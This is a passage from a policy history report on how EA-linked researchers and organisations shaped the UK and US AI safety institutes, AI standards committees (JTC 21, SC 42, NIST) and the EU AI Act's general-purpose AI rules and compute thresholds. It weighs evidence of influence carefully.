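Britain brought people from this research community into government on a larger scale. In 2023 it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, to build a government team that could test the most capable models. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became the taskforce's director.

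The taskforce needed outside help while it recruited. The UK government's list of first partners included ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* names nine partners:

| Partner | What it is | Documented money from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Non-profit that tests AI models | Yes, through its parent, the Alignment Research Center |
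| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit for research and advocacy | Yes, including $5.2m in late 2022 |
| RAND | Think tank | Yes |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit for AI safety research | Yes; the funder helped to start it |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit that studies public input into technology | None found |
| Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity consultancy | None found |
| Advai, Faculty and Trail of Bits | AI and security companies | None found |

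At least four of the nine had therefore taken money from the same donor, though RAND had many other sources of income. Hogarth reports in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that by the autumn the network had grown to 11 organisations, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI.

The Frontier AI Taskforce's first advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, people from national security, and Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Computer Weekly reported that the first researchers had experience at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and at three research groups outside industry: Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Together they had just over 50 years of experience with advanced AI. Seven weeks later the Taskforce claimed 150 years. It had also hired Jade Leung from OpenAI, to work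 on safety protocols, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI.

Politicians and company heads met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. Ilott and Leung recalled in *Our First Year* that the governments concluded powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the same time, Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that the institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Its new research directors were Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who would lead work on AI's effects on society. By May, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, it had more than 30 technical staff and Leung was chief technology officer.

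The appointments only partly support Politico's claim, made shortly before the summit, that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The institute's director was a career official, several senior recruits came from companies, and Chowdhury and Summerfield worked on social effects. However, EA-linked non-profits supplied partners, an adviser and early staff, and those people helped to build the government's testing programme. Their documented role in the institute's work does not establish why Rishi Sunak's government called a summit, or whether the summit's statement would have mentioned catastrophe without them. China and the United States both signed the statement, so its wording had to suit governments with little reason to please a British research community.

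### Paul Christiano and the American institute

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and housed it at NIST, its measurement and standards agency. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Christiano, fearing that his well-known ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that the department had rushed him through the hiring process. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had reportedly chosen him herself.

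VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge" of the situation. It did not say whether they worked at NIST and named nobody who had resigned, so its report is poor evidence of how widespread the objections were. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks that Biden's order had given NIST, such as work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But he understood the staff's apprehension, because NIST had always done well-grounded measurement and now had to test for hypothetical risks.

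RAND's connections caused a separate controversy. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties complained that NIST was planning research grants for the new institute without announcing a competition. RAND was one of the possible recipients.

Raimondo went ahead in April 2024, naming Christiano head of AI safety alongside four other leaders in the NIST announcement *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. One of the four was Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist known for criticising the power of large philanthropic foundations. The leadership therefore did not consist solely of effective altruists, though Christiano held the post closest to the movement's main concern.

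### From safety institute to CAISI and CAISSI

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST announced that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government. The priorities NIST listed in March 2026 were the spread of AI through the economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. CAISI continued to test models, but the list did not mention extinction or loss of control.

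In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a science official from the first Trump administration. An official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to "move in a different direction". Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes Burns's removal after four days to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official saying that Fall's appointment was always temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

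By October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, reported that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Critics feared the White House would tone down the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

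Britain's institute fits fairly well with Haas's expectation that experts' influence in government can outlast the politics that brought them in. It survived a change of government in 2024 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with Irving and Leung's testing programme already in place. The American institute kept its testing function but lost much of its original purpose within two years. Christiano's appointment could not prevent that, because the Commerce Secretary can change the staff's instructions as well as choose who is appointed.

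### Comparison with other routes into government

Think tanks and companies have long supplied governments with staff, and people from EA-linked organisations arrive by the same routes.

| Arrangement | Who pays during the government job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | An outside non-profit | Horizon's fellows in Senate offices |
| Loan from a university or think tank | The home institution, sometimes with reimbursement | Buchanan, from Georgetown to the White House |
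| Direct employment | The government | Christiano at NIST; Irving at the British institute |

The loans depend on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which Politico also cited as the law behind Horizon's salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported from official records that Matheny used the Act to bring Buchanan from CSET into the White House. Open Philanthropy had helped to build CSET, giving it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. It paid for the first Horizon fellows' time in office, but not for Buchanan's. Georgetown paid his salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

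The Washington Examiner also noted that Buchanan helped to restrict chip exports to China, and that in 2025 Anthropic urged Trump to keep the restrictions. That is weak evidence that a donor's interests shaped the policy, because Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the first controls. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

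Other technology donors have paid for government staff too. According to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of several people in the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed to two other fellowships, TechCongress and the programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The AAAS programme has placed thousands of scientists since it began in 1973, while Horizon has placed about a hundred people.

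Industry also sends people directly. Trump's first AI advisers in his second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists. Moves out of government are just as ordinary, and Pirate Wires reports that most of Biden's top AI officials went to universities and think tanks. No public count covers all these routes, so the share of government AI staff who came through EA-linked organisations is unknown. A count would also not show how much each placement matters. In 2023, for example, each of Schumer's three lieutenants on AI had a Horizon fellow in their office.

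## Work inside formal standards bodies

A standards committee acts only when dozens of experts from competing companies and countries broadly agree, which can take years. Some EA-linked researchers have argued since 2019 that working in these committees is worth the effort because a finished standard can reach developers in countries where the researchers have no contacts.

### Cihon's argument for standards

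Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that governments competing to attract AI companies may hesitate to regulate them. If every government hesitates, he argued, the harms could range from biased systems to threats to human life. He thought international rules would help, and preferred that ISO and IEC set them because these bodies already exist and have experience bringing experts to agreement.

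Cihon hoped that standards would spread safe practices and let competing laboratories trust each other a little more. A laboratory that publicly follows a standard reveals something about how it works without publishing its models. But standards also make products cheaper to develop and sell abroad, which is a problem for anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast. Cihon acknowledged this concern and argued that enforced safety standards could counter it, but he did not estimate which effect would be larger.

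A standard's effect depends largely on whether companies have a reason to follow it. A phone maker gains from using the same signals as everyone else, so nobody has to enforce the standard. Safety is more like pollution control, which Cihon described as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both run costly safety tests and 7 if both skip them. If only one skips, it earns 12 by launching first, and its rival earns 5. Each does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both earn 7 instead of 10. Now suppose customers reward certified developers with an extra 3. A developer that tests then earns 13 rather than 12 if its rival tests, and 8 rather than 7 if its rival skips, so both will test.

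Cihon's best example of such a reward was ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates in 2017. World trade rules, public procurement and the demands of multinational customers also help spread standards. Cihon conceded that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems.

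These incentives are weaker for work that is further from a sale. World trade rules on standards cover products and the processes related to them, and customers rarely ask how a company conducts basic research. Cihon found no precedent for a standard governing fundamental research and thought one was unlikely to appear without a deliberate effort by the AI community. This is a serious gap in the strategy, because a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has any customers for it.

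He recommended that leading laboratories hire or train people who understand standards work, and that researchers join the national committees that feed into SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. International non-profits could apply for liaison status. Researchers could also write a specification privately and submit it to a standards body later. For immediate work, he favoured SC 42's group on trustworthiness, especially its report on the robustness of neural networks. At the time, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one.

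### The 2022 call for investment

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who had all commented on Cihon's draft, renewed the call in a 2022 post on the EA Forum. They were concerned with "transformative AI", meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly. They assumed that researchers would find ways to make a catastrophic failure less likely, and that the law would then need to require the leading developers to use them.

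Legislators often adopt technical requirements written elsewhere. In the United States, industry practice often becomes a private standard and then law, whereas in the EU the law often comes first. Either way, if no committee has written down a safety measure, regulators may not have it when they need it. Committees work slowly, so O'Keefe and colleagues wanted people to start work on standards before the best measures were known.

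They advised safety researchers to join existing committees, take part in the European standards process, and turn emerging good practice into precise standards. They also wanted someone to study whether the existing bodies could handle advanced AI. If not, the field might need a new body that published its standards for free and could revise them quickly.

The post openly described the drawbacks. Industry employees fill many of the seats in private standards bodies, which have little democratic accountability and often charge hundreds of dollars for a document. Committee meetings also take safety researchers' time away from research. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a new body partly because they worried that rights of appeal and a required balance of interests might delay safety work. But they wanted the new body to be formally accredited, so it would have had to keep at least some form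 of those procedures.

Cihon raised the most serious doubt in a comment under the post. He wrote that standards mainly spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, and that "it's difficult for them to influence the vanguard". If the greatest danger comes from the most advanced developers, a standard based on what they already do will not restrain them much. He thought a dedicated body for AI safety could make sense.

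Cihon also proposed regularly surveying experts to find out which practices were ready for standardisation. GovAI ran a survey on a similar question the next year. Jonas Schuett, who led it, had commented on a draft of Cihon's post, so the idea may have come from Cihon, though GovAI could easily have thought of it independently.

### SaferAI, the AI Standards Lab and FLI in Europe

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes the AI Act's standards, assigned risk management to its second working group. James Gealy, SaferAI's head of standardisation, supports both JTC 21 and SC 42 and works in particular on the European risk management standard, according to his OECD profile. He previously spent fifteen years in the space industry, where he trained satellite operators and worked on resupply spacecraft. A committee of engineers is more likely to listen to someone with that background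 than to a campaigner.

SaferAI takes part through national delegations. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for the committee, lists SaferAI representatives at the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025 but does not name their countries. About 200 people had registered for the plenary. Joining a delegation gives SaferAI a say in how a country votes, which the European trade union and consumer bodies lack, but it has to agree a position with the companies on the same national committee.

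Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab worked on the same subject from the Netherlands. In May 2024 the group was collecting entries for a "risk catalogue", and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) credits Holtman with a style guide that taught newcomers how to write them. This documented role in drafting is better evidence of influence than attendance alone. But the group later set the catalogue aside to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to resume it in 2026. By July 2026 JTC 21 was working on a checklist of AI risks as a technical report, which cannot give a presumption of conformity.

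FLI's documented contribution is outside the committee. Its website on the AI Act has a newsletter with more than 50,000 subscribers, and Tekla Emborg of FLI and Holtman updated the site's guide to standards. A lawyer who learns about JTC 21 from that guide may later join a national committee, but this effect would be almost impossible to trace.

### The risk management draft beside a proposal

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks until those that remain are "acceptable". The guide by Pouget and colleagues suggests how a standard could clarify that term. It was written for the public, not as a formal submission, but it records what two EA-linked organisations thought a good standard might contain. The table compares it with *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), the 71-page draft that CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 sent out for comment in May 2026.

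| Suggestion in the guide | Draft standard | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Say to whom a risk must be acceptable | Defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society" | Same question, partly answered |
| Explain how to judge the remaining risk, for example with a team from several disciplines | Has clauses on criteria for acceptable risk and on staff competence | Similar content |
| Say when to consult stakeholders, and how | Defines consultation and notes that it is useful when setting the criteria | Similar content |
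| Give techniques for estimating the remaining risk | Has clauses on estimating risk and evaluating what remains | Similar content |
| List known hazards | Gives examples in an annex that is not binding | Similar content |

This is a weaker sort of match because it is in content but not in distinctive wording, and the draft shows older sources for much of that content. It adapts its definition of consultation from ISO 45001, the workplace health and safety standard, and takes another from the standard for medical devices. In May 2024 the working group already expected to use material on medical device risks. Someone unfamiliar with the AI Standards Lab could have arrived at the same headings.

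The order of events is also unclear. Holtman updated the guide in 2025, when the group was already drafting and he knew the committee's work from inside. The guide may therefore resemble the draft because he understood where the work was heading, rather than because it influenced the draft. For instance, he and Emborg expected that the experts would be unable to set numerical limits like those for lead in food, and the draft tells providers to set their own objective criteria without specifying any acceptable level of risk.

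The comments that Gealy, Holtman and everyone else submitted to the working group would settle the matter. In late 2025, the group had more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on the draft. The committee's confidentiality rules keep such exchanges private.

### Companies and consultancies on the committee

SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab have a small presence compared with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified, mostly through LinkedIn searches, 143 people who claimed to be involved in JTC 21.

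| Group | People identified | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not assigned to these groups | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, and nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, so some of the 24 consultants could also speak for the same companies.

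The sample covers only part of the committee. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at more than 300. If there were 300, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 26 per cent, if nobody missing from the sample worked in business, to 78 per cent, if they all did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias in who reports their membership, but consultants have more to gain from advertising it than civil servants do. The Commission concedes that industry provides most of the participants, and calls this normal for highly technical standards.

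Industry also held most of the listed places on the Dutch, French and British national committees, including 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Civil society had 4 per cent of the places on the French committee and two of 89 on the British one. A multinational with offices in several countries can join the national body in each. One expert recalled people from seven countries making similar points, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". SaferAI can also try to work through several national bodies, but with far fewer people.

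Membership lists may overstate how many people shape a standard. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work there and at most five wrote the standards. Lauriane Aufrant, a JTC 21 expert, warned in a StandICT.eu profile that there were too few experts to answer the Commission's request, and Commission officials blamed the same shortage for much of the delay. A non-profit that pays one competent engineer to attend every meeting may therefore have more influence than its share of the seats suggests.

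Such support also comes from sources other than EA-linked donors. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme that funds standards experts, lists work on the risk management draft by a consultant at a Croatian company (*Bruno Banelli*). If SaferAI withdrew, others would keep drafting, though perhaps with less interest in the most capable models.

### Unions, consumers and rights groups

EU law guarantees that workers, consumers, the environment and small businesses are represented in standards work. One body represents each, with some EU funding but no vote. In JTC 21, Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC and Cezara Popovici of ANEC, the consumer body, co-chair a task group on inclusiveness, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Equinet, which brings together equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation also attend.

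In slides for a January 2026 event, ETUC argued that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). National bodies vote, and ETUC does not have the 34 experts it would need to place one with each member of CEN and CENELEC. It can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but says this right has "limited teeth". Another non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it waited nine months for access to documents.

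The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned whether private committees should decide such matters at all. Before the European Parliament voted on the Act, the institute urged members to consider how much political power they were delegating and whether another solution could avoid European standards altogether. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw make a related proposal in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They want the Commission to preside over politically contested digital standards, in the form of "common specifications". Giving civil society or SaferAI more seats would not answer their objection.

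The draft on risk management seems to reflect the rights groups' concerns. It counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, classes everyone under 18 as vulnerable, and has a separate annex on rights. None of its clause headings mentions loss of control or dangerous capabilities. Most of this follows from the Act, which requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ETUC and 5Rights Foundation cannot take credit for it either, by the test applied to SaferAI.

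The committee's longest dispute was over whether to use the existing ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources describe a strong push for this from large American companies, and the argument held up work for more than a year before JTC 21 started on the separate standard that the Commission wanted. The companies had a numerical advantage, but the Commission could refuse to recognise a standard that did not fit the Act. In 2024 JTC 21 also declined to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO/IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context", as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports.

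### SC 42, the international committee

People outside industry have even less of a place in SC 42. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined the committee, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards under discussion in Europe, and six of them worked for companies. The union and consumer bodies that are guaranteed a place in European standards work do not automatically have one in SC 42.

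Gealy's work is the clearest current link between SC 42 and an EA-linked organisation. It does not establish influence, because no published SC 42 document attributes a clause to him or to SaferAI. SC 42 also now has a series on the robustness of neural networks, the project Cihon most favoured. But its members had begun the first report before he recommended joining them, so the series is not evidence that anyone took his advice.

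Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development. The main projects include guidance on the risks of generative AI, the functional safety of AI systems, and a common format for reporting incidents. All could reduce accidents, but none of the listed titles mentions catastrophic risk or the most capable models.

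A committee with wide membership may be a poor place to settle the hardest safety questions. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares SC 42, which includes countries such as Brazil, Egypt and India, with a smaller group of states that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul. It rates the smaller group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and describes it as better suited to setting safety thresholds for frontier models. An EA-linked expert who wants such thresholds soon would probably choose the smaller group, but would then have to persuade the excluded countries to accept the result.

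### The Berkeley guidance and NIST

American researchers could take part more easily, because NIST drafts its own frameworks and invites public comments. In 2022 Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* as a resource for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Barrett worked with the University of California, Berkeley. The paper's clearest tie to an EA-funded organisation is Hendrycks, who co-founded CAIS. Cihon named Barrett's work with NIST as a model of how one person could represent the safety community in a standards process.

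Barrett and colleagues wanted developers to look for unintended uses and misuses of a system, assess factors that could lead to catastrophe, and report what they found. NIST's framework, published in January 2023, applies to AI of every kind and is much more general. However, it advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying any system that presents catastrophic risks, until they can sufficiently manage those risks.

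| Berkeley guidance | NIST framework | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Include factors that could lead to catastrophe in risk assessments | Stop development and deployment safely while catastrophic risks are present | Same concern, different instruction |

The two texts cover the same subject, but the guidance describes what assessors should look for, while NIST's text describes what managers should do after finding it. The guidance is good evidence that Barrett and colleagues tried to contribute, which makes the case stronger than proximity alone would. It is weak evidence that NIST would otherwise have left catastrophe out, because they presented their advice as meeting a need that NIST had already identified.

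In 2023 Barrett and other Berkeley researchers then published a profile, a supplement that applies NIST's framework to general-purpose models and adds detail that NIST had left out. In July 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute issued draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. Like the Berkeley work, the draft recommends that developers anticipate misuse and assess the risk before they release a model. By then, several AI companies had adopted policies with similar steps, and President Biden's executive order had directed NIST to work on dangerous capabilities. The Berkeley profile is therefore one of at least three plausible sources for the draft's approach.

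NIST also hears from many people. It revised its plan for international work on AI standards after 57 comments and a discussion with a consortium of outside organisations (NIST, 2024).

### The European timetable in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline of 30 April 2025 and then a revised one of 31 August. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to finish by the last quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, a summary of the announcement. If a draft passes its enquiry vote, they can now publish it without the usual second vote. This saves months but removes a chance for national bodies to object, so the experts who write the first full draft gain influence. The Commission also gained influence by deciding to check each requested standard before the enquiry instead of at the end.

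In July 2026 the Luxembourg data sheet listed EN 18286, on quality management, as published. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, datasets, logging, transparency and human oversight were still in development. The risk management draft had entered its enquiry on 7 May, and its listed publication date is 30 March 2027, later than the target for the whole set. After that, the Commission must still cite it in the Official Journal.

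In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first of those duties would have applied, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If JTC 21 keeps to its date, providers will have about eight months to apply the risk management standard before the first deadline, less than the year Holtman and Emborg had thought desirable.

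Corporate Europe Observatory has complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the standards work. In a 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified several aspects of its role, including its officials' involvement in JTC 21.

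### Why the standards cover high-risk systems

The scope of the European standards was set before the boom in chatbots. The Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and it focused on systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. JTC 21 first met two months later. The Commission circulated a draft request for standards in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It adopted the request a year after circulating the draft, while legislators were still negotiating over general-purpose models. When the Commission updated the request in 2025 to match the final Act, it kept the same scope. The rules for general-purpose models went into a separate code of practice, which was quicker to write.

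The risk management standard's method also suits a product better than a general-purpose model. A provider starts with the system's intended purpose, then works through foreseeable misuse, hazards and harms. This is manageable for software that ranks job applicants. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses in advance, which could include writing a cover letter, finding a flaw in a bank's software or explaining a laboratory technique.

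Cihon's doubt about the vanguard also applies here. Under the Act, providers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which, according to the draft, need not include experimental research. Many of the tests and safeguards for the most capable models are still experimental, so a committee that follows the definition has good reason to leave them out. The Commission may later request standards for other parts of the Act, but for now the experts whom SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab have sent to JTC 21 are writing rules mainly for AI other than the most capable models.

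## General-purpose AI and compute thresholds in law

The standards JTC 21 is writing do not cover the most capable AI models, but the AI Act does. Its chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models applies the strictest duties mainly to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Neither the chapter nor the threshold was in the European Commission's draft of April 2021. FLI campaigned for the EU to cover general-purpose AI, and GovAI researchers were early advocates of compute thresholds.

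### A draft built on intended purpose

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) points out that a general-purpose system has no particular purpose, and that users can adapt it to many tasks with different levels of risk. Under the draft, most duties would have fallen on the company that turned a language model into a CV screener, even if that company knew little about how the developer had trained the model.

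In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU law, proposed a text that mentioned general-purpose systems for the first time but largely exempted their developers. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) later compared the effort to accommodate such systems to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

### FLI's campaign and the French text

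The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 and published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) that August. On 21 March 2022 its president, Max Tegmark, addressed a European Parliament hearing by video link. According to Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, he asked that general-purpose systems be required to comply with Article 15 of the draft, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. FLI also ran a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

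In May 2022 France, which had taken over the Council presidency, proposed extending the Act to general-purpose systems. Developers would have to show that these systems had appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain a risk management system. Jones (2022) announced in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* that "France backs major FLI position".

The French text contained what Tegmark had asked for, but the shared wording is weak evidence of influence. "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" was the Commission's title for Article 15, so anyone extending the draft's existing requirements would have used the same words. The workshop is also weak evidence, because it was for Parliament staff and the French text came from the Council. Jones mentions no meeting with the officials who wrote that text.

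The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was not the only organisation that wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. Its briefing from the same month, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), cites a paper in which ALLAI, an organisation focused on responsible AI, warned that leaving these systems out could stifle innovation. In October FLI published a letter in which ten civil society groups asked for obligations on the systems' developers before release. The groups included the digital rights organisations EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

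Outsiders thought FLI had influence. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico report from November 2022, describes a three-person FLI team that had influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to European Parliament member Axel Voss, considered FLI pragmatic and legally and technically competent, if sometimes too worried about technology. His opinion is better evidence than FLI's newsletters because he worked on the Act and had no reason to flatter FLI. But he was describing the quality of FLI's arguments and did not credit it with any particular clause.

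The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, with a new section on general-purpose AI. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the definition, which came from the French presidency. The definition covered any system that its provider intended "to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating.

### ChatGPT and the Parliament's position

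France proposed covering general-purpose AI six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council adopted its position six days after the release. The release therefore cannot be why national governments first agreed to cover general-purpose AI.

In April 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation argued that the EU AI Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute counted more than 50 institutional and individual signatories. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of effective altruism, was one of the lead authors. According to the Mozilla Foundation, its president, Mark Surman, wanted rules for tools such as ChatGPT because hospitals and banks would use them, and he warned against "being distracted by hype". People could therefore support the Future of Life Institute's position on the scope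 of the Act while rejecting its reasons.

The Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023. It defined a general-purpose system as one that can be adapted to many applications it was not specifically designed for, so a provider could no longer avoid the definition by claiming to have intended a narrow use. It also introduced a separate category of "foundation models", whose developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks and document and register their models.

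### Resistance from France, Germany and Italy

The Council and the Parliament then had to agree on a single text. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) tried to answer the economic objection in advance, arguing that investment in computing power, data and talent, rather than regulation, would decide Europe's future in AI.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and wanted the law to focus on applications. Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed regulating general-purpose AI. Since then, a group of French researchers had founded Mistral AI in Paris to build foundation models. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha both lobbied against strict rules.

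Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places fairly light duties on the providers of most general-purpose models. They must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy, though providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. These duties are binding, but providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, which partly preserves the approach the three governments preferred.

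These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (Farrell and Emborg 2025, on FLI's website). The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The July 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties did not change these dates, according to the National Law Review.

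### FLI's effect and ChatGPT's effect

FLI's best claim to influence concerns timing. The Act would probably have covered general-purpose models without its campaign, since ALLAI and the digital rights groups might still have raised the gap, and after ChatGPT it is hard to imagine the Parliament leaving the best-known AI product in the world outside an AI law. But if nobody had raised the matter in 2022, the Council might have entered the final negotiations with the Slovenian exemption as its position. The three governments could then have defended a text that already suited them, instead of having to retreat from one they had helped to adopt. The public record does not show how much of that early start is due to FLI and how much to French officials who had noticed the problem themselves.

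ChatGPT probably had more effect on the form of the rules. The French text applied existing requirements to general-purpose systems, whereas the final Act places separate duties on the underlying models and has an upper tier for systemic risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, attributes these separate rules, including their compute thresholds, to the arrival of models such as ChatGPT during the negotiations.

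### Why researchers proposed counting compute

A law with an upper tier needs a way to decide which models belong in it, preferably before anyone can use them. "Training compute" is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. An NVIDIA A100 chip can perform 312 trillion of these operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in that week would take about 53,000 such chips.

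In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, both then at GovAI, set out the case for using training compute in regulation. They rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute predict their training material better, which tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them.

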